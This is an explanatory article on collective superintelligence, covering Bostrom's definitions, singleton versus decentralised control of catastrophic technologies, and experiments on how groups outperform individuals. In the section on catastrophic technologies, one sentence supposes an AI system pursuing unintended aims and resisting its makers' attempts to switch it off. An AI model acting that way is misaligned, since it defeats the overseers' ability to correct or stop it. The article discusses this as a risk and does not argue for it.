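# Collective superintelligence and decentralised approaches to catastrophic technology risk

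## Superintelligence, catastrophic technology and who holds control

Collective superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across a wide range of fields. Bostrom meant it for something that does not exist yet, but other writers, mostly people interested in markets, think human civilisation is already something of the kind, because it makes computers by the million even though no single person could make one from scratch.

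A separate debate concerns whether one authority or many parties should control technologies that could cause a catastrophe, and the defences against them. Several authors contribute to both this debate and the one about intelligence, and a good part of the argument over control depends on an opinion about how clever and how well behaved civilisation is without a controller.

### Three ways to be superintelligent

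In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces this definition along with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. The definition requires breadth, so it excludes AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else.

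A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

The three forms of superintelligence suit different work. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. Collectives do best on jobs that split into parts that can be done at the same time. The explainer *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of a company, which can design every part of a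 smartphone but can't write an operating system in one minute, however many employees it has. Bostrom thinks these differences matter less in the long run, since a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others.

Collective superintelligence may not be a separate form at all. A single very fast mind could do the members' tasks one after another without having to communicate between them, so a comparable speed superintelligence could presumably do whatever a collective can. A fast system could also vary its approach, as the reading-group guide notes, which may answer the objection that groups bring together people who know different things. This argument may well be right for machines. But nobody can run a human brain at ten times its speed, so humans have had to get their extra intelligence by combining, and the question about civilisation is therefore about the collective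 form.

Current usage has also moved towards the collective case. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, where a group means tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists with ten years to spend on a single problem. They set the bar that high partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, since one artificial superintelligence might itself consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

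### Technologies that could cause a catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold at which a dangerous technology counts as catastrophic. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) sets it at harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting more than a decade. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold well short of extinction, to pick out harms bad enough that people who dislike surveillance and world government might accept more of both to prevent them.

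At the height of the Cold War there were some 70,000 nuclear warheads, yet only nine states have any today and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Treaties explain part of this, and physics explains a good deal of the rest, because nobody can build a bomb without some kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either one is hard and costs a great deal. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Even in the version he calls optimistic, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities, and governments end up banning glass.

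Engineered pathogens worry people because they might bring the real world closer to that imagined one. Altering a virus to spread more easily or kill more often takes skill, equipment and information rather than a rare metal, and all three can become easier to get. Bostrom considers the possibility that do-it-yourself tools could let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions, but he does not claim that such tools exist.

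People could use advanced AI to attack others, or an AI system could pursue aims its makers never intended and resist their attempts to switch it off. Misuse is the easier danger to quantify. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain administrator powers, so the same list would be useful to an attacker.

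This kind of work can be expensive now, but the same report estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The projection assumes that the trend continues for a decade, which is not guaranteed, and defenders would benefit from the same lower costs as attackers. Still, if costs fall roughly that far, scarcity will not limit AI the way scarce plutonium has limited nuclear weapons.

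### One power at the top, or several

The standard vocabulary for describing who holds control comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A multipolar world, such as the present one, has several powers, none able to dominate all the rest.

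A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, has a single agency at the top, however many people have a say in what that agency does. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a friendly machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom even allows for a singleton without a government, such as a moral code that people everywhere enforced on one another, provided it directed their behaviour closely enough. A singleton can also contain a great variety of people and groups with goals of their own, as a liberal state does.

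According to Bostrom, any singleton could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which both sides would be better off if both stopped but neither dares to stop alone. However, a singleton would have no rivals or neighbours to help correct its failures. When one state among many ruins its economy, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours provide a model for reform. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

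### Two meanings of "decentralised"

People who dislike the idea of a singleton usually say they want decentralised control, but that term covers two quite different arrangements. Under independent possession, many parties hold a technology and any one of them can use it alone. Under joint control, several parties must agree before anyone can use it.

If every laboratory and hobbyist can buy a machine for DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, each has independent possession of the technology. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers could instead sell synthesis as a service. A customer would then need a provider to accept the order, so at least two parties would have to agree. This is a restriction, as Bostrom presents it, but it is also a weak form of joint control. It requires no world authority, and no single firm has to own the whole business.

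The risk of misuse rises with the number of holders who can use a dangerous technology alone, and falls as more holders must agree before it is used. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year, through malice or error, independently of the others. If a hundred holders can act alone, the chance that at least one misuses it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If use requires the agreement of three holders, the chance that all three would misuse it in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million.

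Both figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If one false alarm or fashionable mistake can sway all the holders together, the figures move back towards 1 per cent, and most of the benefit of the extra signatures disappears.

Spreading independent possession is a bad idea for a weapon but often a very good one for a protective technology. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 30 per cent chance of producing a working vaccine in time. If each can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If all ten must agree before work starts, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, it starts only about 35 per cent of the time. The decision is harder for technologies that can serve as both weapon and defence, such as AI systems that search for flaws in software.

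Joint control can also be a singleton. A council of states that governed every dangerous technology and could put down any challenge to its decisions would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, however many votes those decisions required. A treaty body with authority over only one technology would fall well short of that.

### Where the ideas came from

Much of this discussion goes back to *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", automatic defences designed to protect without threatening anyone. But the book's plan also concentrates some power in a "leading force" of cooperating democracies, under checks and balances, because Drexler doubted that a balance of power could hold once falling a single day behind might be fatal. Nanotechnology has since developed along other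 lines, but the worry about sudden leads now applies to AI.

Two years later, in *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed software in which programs trade computing resources with one another. They also suggested that human society as a whole may be the most intelligent system known. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and his 2019 paper added the vulnerable world hypothesis, according to which some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless governance becomes far stronger.

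The computer scientist Mark S. Miller, Drexler's co-author in 1988, returned to the subject in *Gaming the Future* (2022), written with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson. Its opening overview, Foresight Institute's *2. OVERVIEW*, argues that voluntary cooperation raises civilisation's "adaptive intelligence" and warns against handing the means of violence to a central power without checks. The revised edition, Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, keeps that argument but drops a claim that blockchains make institutions incorruptible. It also connects the book with d/acc, the programme of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

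Buterin set out d/acc, the idea of speeding up protective technologies that do not concentrate power, in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. The essay objects to plans for saving the world that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted by the news site Unchained). Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, expands the "d" into decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. According to the news site Coinlive, the later essay also proposes a global "soft pause" mechanism for AI hardware. Such a pause would not work if each owner could ignore it, so even a decentralised programme needs more than independent ownership of hardware.

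### Above civilisation or inside it

Whether someone worried about pathogens or AI favours central control depends partly on how intelligent they think civilisation already is. If civilisation is a superintelligence whose parts check one another, a single body placed above it looks like a smaller mind overruling a larger one, and it makes more sense to bring new powers in as further participants, subject to the same checks. *Gaming the Future* takes this view of AI. Its chapter on the subject, Foresight Institute's *9. WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, treats the main task as preparing the existing framework of cooperation for "a diversity of intelligences pursuing a diversity of goals". The case for central control is much stronger if civilisation is a crowd of rivals who cannot stop an arms race that frightens all of them.

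Both descriptions can be true. Miller and Drexler judge a society's intelligence by how well it achieves individuals' goals, and they accept that society as a whole will typically have no goals. A civilisation could score extremely well by giving its members nearly anything they asked for, and still have no way to refuse a few who asked for a weapon that could destroy it.

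## What it takes for a group to count as superintelligent

Some people call civilisation a superintelligence, while others think nothing is superintelligent yet. They often agree about what civilisation can do but disagree about what a superintelligence must be able to do. Published definitions differ in what a group has to outperform and in how many things it has to be good at, so the same company can meet one definition but not another.

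### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom's 2014 definition, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces, compares a collective superintelligence with every existing thinking system, including groups, so a company doesn't qualify just by being cleverer than its staff. Bostrom thinks even a 50 per cent rise in world population would fall well short. An imaginary planet with today's communications and a million times today's population would qualify.

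Sixteen years earlier, Bostrom had used a different test. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do some things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

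Bostrom's 2014 definition no longer requires the group as a whole to be an intellect. It doesn't require wisdom either, and he allows that a collective superintelligence could invent most kinds of technology and still neglect to guard against its own destruction.

### A bar fixed to a date

No group that exists today can meet the 2014 definition, because it would have to vastly outperform every current cognitive system, including itself. Bostrom uses the early twenty-first century as the baseline and accepts that an earlier one would give a different answer. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago, and by the standards of that time humanity today might be close to superintelligent.

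One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* found this strange. If something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one would expect something similar when an organisation reaches that level. It is hard to see why a threshold would matter if its level depended on the kind of thing being measured.

Another participant replied that Bostrom is mainly interested in a system that could overpower everyone else alive at the time. Walmart and South Korea are more capable in general than any living person, but neither is likely to become invincible against rival companies or states. An AI built in 2100 would not worry Bostrom much if it was far ahead of the people of 2014 but stupid compared with the people of 2100.

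The reply seems right about danger. But it makes superintelligence a measure of advantage over others that exist at the same time, and there is no other world economy to compare ours with.

Because the date is fixed, the standard does not rise as civilisation improves, and a later civilisation could gradually surpass it without anyone building a separate mind. Some fields have already advanced a lot since 2014. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. So far the largest advances have been in mathematics and software, but the definition requires many very general domains.

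### Beating the best member

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, use a far lower bar, which they present as a minimal test of collective intelligence and not of superintelligence. Let fᵢ(x) be what member i produces when working alone on problem x, and let g be what the group produces under some pattern of interaction I. The group shows collective intelligence when

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > maxᵢ fᵢ(x)

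Under the formula, a group counts as superintelligent only if its output is better than its best member's. The formula includes the pattern of interaction because members who never read each other's work are working separately, however many there are. The paper's subject, a social network of more than two million AI agents, failed the test. The definition also requires the group to outperform its best member without a hierarchy or protocol set up in advance, since the paper is about whether cooperation arises by itself. Taken literally, that would exclude every company with a management hierarchy, so it makes sense to drop this requirement when judging ordinary human groups.

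Whether a group outperforms individuals depends on which individuals it is compared with. Suppose four people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram pig at 80, 99, 105 and 132 kilograms. The average of their guesses is 104, an error of 4 kilograms, while their individual errors average 14.5. The group is much more accurate than its average member, but less accurate than the person who guessed 99 or a rival group whose average guess was 102.

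AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* concludes from a preliminary survey that individuals often lose to groups of similar average intelligence. That is good evidence about how groups compare with their average member, but a group could beat such an individual and still do worse than its own best member.

The best-member test can be too hard for a large group. The formula compares the group with whoever did best on each problem, and often nobody can know who that is until afterwards. Among a thousand people guessing the pig's weight, someone will probably be almost exactly right by luck, and the crowd's average has to beat that guess. It may be fairer to compare the group with the member who does best over many problems.

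A test that compares a group with the best individual can also be too easy to pass. AI Impacts mentions the pencil, which takes so many different skills to make that no one person could do it. Even a badly run pencil industry would therefore pass.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, applies roughly this standard to superintelligence itself. In a November 2025 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligent because they have capabilities that individual humans lack.

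Calling a group superintelligent whenever it outperforms each of its members seems too generous, since a quiz team can answer more questions than any one player could. Weyl also gives weight to whether a system monitors its own functioning and responds to new information with an internal logic. A quiz team might fail on that, but Weyl gives no threshold for it.

### Google DeepMind's bar

Genewein and colleagues set the bar much higher, at tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with only the technology and textbooks of 2010. They say the system should also be faster, perhaps ten or more times faster.

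Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 person-years. At ten times the speed, the system would have one year to outperform them. A human group no more efficient per person would need 300,000 people just to match the experts, and the work would have to divide perfectly among them.

Under this definition, a superintelligence must outperform a human collective, meaning the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or a team of the ideal size. Anything that does so also outperforms the best individual, so the definition doesn't require deciding whether an AI made of many copies is an individual or a group.

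The date serves a different purpose from Bostrom's. It fixes the standard of "human performance", which would otherwise keep rising as better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Experts limited to 2010 technology and ten years could not do that.

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would qualify if it did almost as well alone as with help from a large group of humans. They rejected this partly because the bar might be much higher, since people could keep adding something useful to very advanced systems. They also thought the name would mislead, because getting outputs that humans find worthwhile would still require humans.

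The report does not always apply its own standard. It describes human organisations as "superintelligent social and organizational entities", yet it also says that tens of thousands of experts is roughly the size of a large corporation. Such a corporation is therefore about as big as the group a superintelligence has to outperform.

### Breadth, height and goals

The breadth requirement that excludes AlphaGo can also count against groups. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations are intelligent, partly because they are effective at getting results. It reports that the AI-risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser disagreed because he thought organisations were less versatile than humans.

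A group can do more work than any of its members, or more kinds of work, without doing any one task better. AI Impacts gives the examples of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any of its doctors. Neither group necessarily treats a given patient better than the best doctor would. Similarly, the explanatory site AISafety.info argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded.

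The physics community produced general relativity because Einstein was in it. This counts in the community's favour only if a group gets credit for what one member does. Genewein and colleagues give that credit, so in their sense a well-run group can never be worse than its best member. Bostrom's 1998 remark about conversation holds only if the group does not get that credit, because otherwise a customer who rings a company's help desk is having a real-time conversation with the company.

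A group can be much cleverer than its members when it has time to prepare, but no cleverer when it has to react immediately. The reading-group guide gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person would. Any extra intelligence the company brings went into hiring and procedures, perhaps months earlier.

A stock market combines many people's information into prices, but it has no goals. This makes it hard to assess with the Legg–Hutter score, the measure that inspired the DeepMind definitions. The score is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more, and it assumes that the agent acts and receives rewards. Companies fit that description better, although whether they have goals of their own is disputed.

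A reader's comment under the AI Impacts article argues that companies are not superintelligences by comparing them with markets. Most people would dismiss anyone who claimed to predict 10 per cent moves in the shares of large companies from public information, but not someone who said that a company could do 10 per cent better by changing course. Share prices also often jump when a company fires its chief executive. However, nobody knows how to get a stock market to design a nuclear power plant, which a company can at least attempt. A reply objects that efficiency is relative, so a company could be less efficient than the market and still be far more effective than a person.

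### Five cases

The table applies these tests to five groups. Some entries are judgements, especially those for the stock market and for the comparison with experts.

| Test | Accounting firm | Aircraft maker | Stock market | Scientific community | World economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what no person can do alone | Yes, in volume | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beats its average member | Yes, in volume | Yes | Yes, at pricing | Yes | Yes |
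| Beats its best member | In volume; perhaps not on one audit | Yes | Usually, at pricing | Yes, on large problems | Yes |
| Is far ahead of rival groups | No | No | Perhaps, at pricing | Has no real rival | Has no rival |
| Covers very many domains | No | No | No | Many, within research | Yes |
| Is an intellect far above the best people in nearly every field (Bostrom's 1998 test) | No | No | No | No | No |
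| Vastly outperforms every current system (Bostrom's 2014 test) | No | No | No | No | No, by definition |
| Beats tens of thousands of experts at nearly everything, ten times faster | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Has goals of its own | Disputed | Disputed | No | Probably not | Probably not |

Whether the accounting firm passes the best-member test depends on what counts as one task. The firm's best accountant may do a single audit just as well alone, but no accountant could come close to completing a thousand audits by April. Under the definitions that require breadth, the firm fails however the task is defined. The aircraft maker fails those too, even though no engineer could build an airliner alone.

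Applying the best-member test to the stock market requires evidence on whether some investors can reliably outguess prices. If they can, the market fails the test even at pricing, the one thing it does well.

The choice of definition matters most for the world economy. Weyl's reasoning would count it as a superintelligence and Bostrom's 2014 definition would not, even if they agreed on all the facts. Bostrom's definition holds the economy to a standard that the economy itself sets, so no discovery about how well it solves problems could make it qualify. The scientific community is in nearly the same position, except that someone could also reject it for being good only at research.

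Whether the economy meets the DeepMind bar is an empirical question. The world has enough skilled people to put 300,000 of them on one problem for a year, with better tools than the experts of 2010 had. They could probably beat those experts on problems that split easily into parts. But extra people help much less when each step depends on the one before, and the definition requires success on virtually all tasks.

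Even if the economy passed the test, it would only have outperformed a fixed group of its own members, the experts from 2010. Such a result, however impressive, cannot show whether the economy could compete with an outside rival such as a new AI system.

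## How groups outperform their members and where they stop

A group can outperform its members by averaging their guesses, counting their votes, searching in more places or dividing up the work. Each method fails under different conditions, so a civilisation can be far better than any individual at one kind of problem and hardly better at another.

### Averaging

When people guess a quantity, some guess too high and others too low, so averaging cancels part of the error. Suppose no one systematically guesses too high or too low, and each person's error has variance s² (the average squared error). If the errors are independent, the average of n guesses has an error variance of s²/n, so the average of a hundred guesses is typically off by a tenth as much as a single guess.

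In practice, people who read the same newspapers or trained at the same university tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two members have correlation r, the error variance of the average is

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding members shrinks the second term but not the first. When r is 0.2, the variance can never fall below 0.2s², which is what five independent judges would achieve. In general, a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges. With r at 0.2, ten people are already equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges, so adding a million more people contributes the equivalent of less than 1.5.

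Clemen and Winkler (1985) made the general point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that this also applies to AI models: nine models classifying pairs of sentences were worth about two independent votes.

Averaging also cannot remove a bias that the whole crowd shares. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes three experiments, each with more than a hundred guesses, about the number of candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The average was 1.8 per cent out for the strip, 16.5 per cent for the candies and 28.4 per cent for the book, according to *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022).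 The best individual guess was within 2 per cent every time. For the candies and the book, there was an ideal group size, beyond which larger groups were less likely to come close. This is because a small group's average varies enough to be right occasionally, whereas a very large crowd's average stays near the same wrong number.

*Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) found that real crowds beat all their members in less than 2 per cent of forecasts, and most of their members in less than 70 per cent. Artificial crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members nearly every time, so bias probably explains much of the difference.

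Some people recommend diversity as the cure, citing the diversity prediction theorem. This is an identity in which the crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. For the four people who guessed the weight of the 100-kilogram pig, that is 362.5 − 346.5 = 16, the square of the crowd's 4-kilogram error. But more varied guesses reduce the crowd's error only if the variance rises by more than the members' average squared error does. If a fifth person guessed 180 kilograms, the guesses would be much more varied, but their average would be off by 19.2 kilograms instead of 4. In Reia and Fontanari's data, crowds whose guesses varied more tended to have larger errors.

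Conversation can make averaging worse. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) reports from earlier experiments that when members see one another's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the crowd can become less accurate. It therefore makes sense to collect estimates before a discussion starts. Other ways of combining people's work require them to talk to each other, so a group may have to choose between the benefits of averaging and those of discussion.

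### Voting

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes on questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If voters decide independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, larger groups are more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, a group of eleven about 75 per cent and a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

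The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than its individual members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time. Even intelligent voters can do worse than a coin toss, because some questions are misleading. If most people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, asking more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

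Correlated errors limit voting much as they limit averaging. If a misleading report persuades everybody to choose the wrong answer before one vote in ten, no majority, however large, can be right more than 90 per cent of the time. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) recounts Ladha's 1992 finding that positive correlation between voters weakens Condorcet's result. It also points out that open-ended writing provides nothing natural to count in a vote. People can vote on whether a bridge is safe only after someone has designed it.

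### Diversity

Designing something is more like a search, and a search can stall when everyone looks in the same places. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated this with 2,000 possible solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a simple program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved forward by one of its steps whenever that led to a better solution, and stopped when none did. In a group, the programs took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, until none could find an improvement.

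With steps of up to 12 places, groups of ten programs chosen at random reached an average value of 94.5. Groups of the ten programs that did best alone reached 92.6, because the best programs tended to use the same steps and get stuck in the same places. However, the programs hardly differed in ability, so picking at random gave up little individual ability. In one typical run, the best program scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

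Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four main assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver always finds the best solution.
- Whenever the group has not reached the best solution, some solver in the population can improve on what it has.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Suppose someone draws N solvers at random from this population, with repeats allowed, and selects the best N₁. With probability one, there are values of N and N₁ for which a separate random draw of N₁ solvers outperforms the selected group.

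In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The formal version of the third assumption required only that some solver would change the solution, so solvers could switch between two equally good solutions without improving on either. Ruling out such ties repairs the proof.

The charge of triviality is more serious. Because the draw allows repeats, a large enough pool of N solvers contains many copies of the single best one. The elite group consists entirely of those copies, so it gets stuck wherever one of them would. The random group, if it is large enough, contains every kind of solver and always finds the best solution. In Thompson's illustration, there are six distinct solvers, and fifty random draws from the six beat the best fifty out of 10,000 draws. Both groups include the same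 solver more than once, which is impossible for an employer hiring from six applicants.

Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random group, which suggested that randomness caused the result. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that the mathematical criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but found value in the point about randomness. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reported that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. In their replication of the original simulation, random groups won in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs.

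Grim and colleagues nevertheless found an important weakness in the original simulation. Its values were completely random, so the "best" programs were just the luckiest, and their success on one problem did not predict success on the next. When neighbouring solutions had similar values, as similar car designs might have similar fuel economy, ability carried over between problems and groups of experts typically won. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, reached a similar conclusion with a new theorem in which ability beats diversity once the copies are removed. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept that diversity may sometimes win but think these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

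Hong and Page seem right that a second expert who would get stuck in exactly the same place as the first adds nothing to a search, but it doesn't follow that experts should be chosen at random. Disagreement alone also doesn't seem to be enough in real groups. In *DeliChess* (2026), a study of people discussing chess puzzles, groups improved more when their members' initial solutions varied in quality (a correlation of about 0.3), but variety in the moves they first chose made no detectable difference. Perhaps the groups that improved already had a member with a good answer and the others listened, although a correlation can't establish that.

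### Division of labour and prices

Most of what civilisation does better than individuals comes from people learning different jobs. AI Impacts notes that teaching someone a skill usually takes less effort than having them work it out alone. A group can also keep a skill long after its inventor has died. But the group needs some way to decide who does what.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could do this well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and that information may be useless by the time a ministry hears of it. Statistics would not solve the problem, because they leave out the local details that make the knowledge useful.

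Hayek thought prices could do much of a central planner's work. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for tin, the price rises. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin or switch to other metals, without needing to know why the price rose or care about other users. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) lists markets among the cases where selfish behaviour can solve a collective problem as a side effect.

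Prices fail when the people who trade do not bear the full cost. A laboratory that orders genetic material pays for the synthesis, but not for the risk of starting an epidemic among strangers. Prices can also be wrong when traders copy each other, because their errors are correlated. Hayek's argument is about allocating ordinary resources, which takes an enormous amount of local knowledge. Banning a single substance takes much less, although finding the people who break the ban may take a lot.

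### Work that does not divide

Some jobs do not split up at all. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast two things chimpanzees do: several can hunt together, but they can't easily share the work of cracking a nut with a stone. Most human projects fall somewhere in between. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest speed-up that n workers can achieve when a share f of the work has to happen in sequence:

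speed-up = 1 / [f + (1 − f)/n]

If a job takes one person 100 days and 10 of those days are steps that must follow one another, no number of helpers can finish it in less than 10 days. A 10 per cent serial share therefore limits the speed-up to a factor of ten. The expression in brackets is the same as in the averaging formula, with the serial share in place of the correlation, and in both formulas the small part that does not shrink as the group grows sets the limit.

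Members also have to keep each other informed. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible conversations grows roughly with the square of the group's size.

| Members | Worth in independent judges (r = 0.2) | Greatest speed-up (10% serial) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 45 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 9.17 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 9.91 | 499,500 |

The first two limits only make extra members useless, but communication can make them reduce the group's output. Suppose everyone works a 40-hour week and must spend one hour with each colleague. The team's remaining working time peaks at 420 hours, with 20 or 21 people. In a team of 40, each person has one hour left, so the team does only as much work as one person alone.

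Large organisations survive because most of their members never speak to each other. A simple hierarchy of 1,000 people needs only 999 links between a manager and a subordinate. Prices and shared documents also reduce the need for conversation. The disadvantage of a hierarchy is that a few people handle most of the information, and a mistake at the top reaches everybody below.

### What experiments on groups have found

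AI Impacts lists seven studies, mostly from before 1960, that compare groups with individuals or with other groups. In Gordon's 1924 study of weight estimates, group averages were more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better. Gurnee found in 1936 that groups got through mazes faster and with fewer wrong moves. In Thorndike's 1938 study, groups did better at completing vocabulary tests and limericks and solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords.

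Shaw's 1932 experiment gives some idea of why groups do better. Four-person groups solved reasoning problems far more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, the suggestions groups rejected were mostly wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. However, Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups of four did no better than pairs at a game like twenty questions. In 2015, McHaney and colleagues found that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting lies than newly formed ones.

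A group that beats one person may simply have had more attempts. If one person in five can solve a puzzle, at least one of four people working separately will solve it 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent, of the time. A fair test would compare a group with the same number of people working apart. For AI systems, *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a team with a single agent that has the same computing budget.

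The puzzle calculation also assumes that people can recognise the right answer. *The more the merrier?* found that larger groups might not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is correct. The groups it studied did not interact, so free-riding and long meetings did not cause this result.

Researchers have also tested whether some groups do better than others across many kinds of task. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer from this a general factor of individual intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for an equivalent in groups in two studies with 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation, then played checkers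 against a computer. One factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in task scores, and the next for only 18 per cent. A group's score on the first factor correlated with its performance at checkers at 0.52, while its members' average intelligence did not significantly predict that performance.

The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results. Across both studies, the factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with the intelligence of its smartest member (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and worse if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

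Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence was too weak to establish such a factor. The factor explained little of the variation in scores on many tasks. In Woolley's first study, for example, its correlation with brainstorming was 0.38, so it explained about 14 per cent of the variation. They also thought some groups might not have been trying. A group that makes no effort scores badly on everything, which makes scores correlate across tasks for reasons unrelated to ability.

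Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. In a later and larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The way members worked together was the best predictor of collective intelligence, ahead of individual skill.

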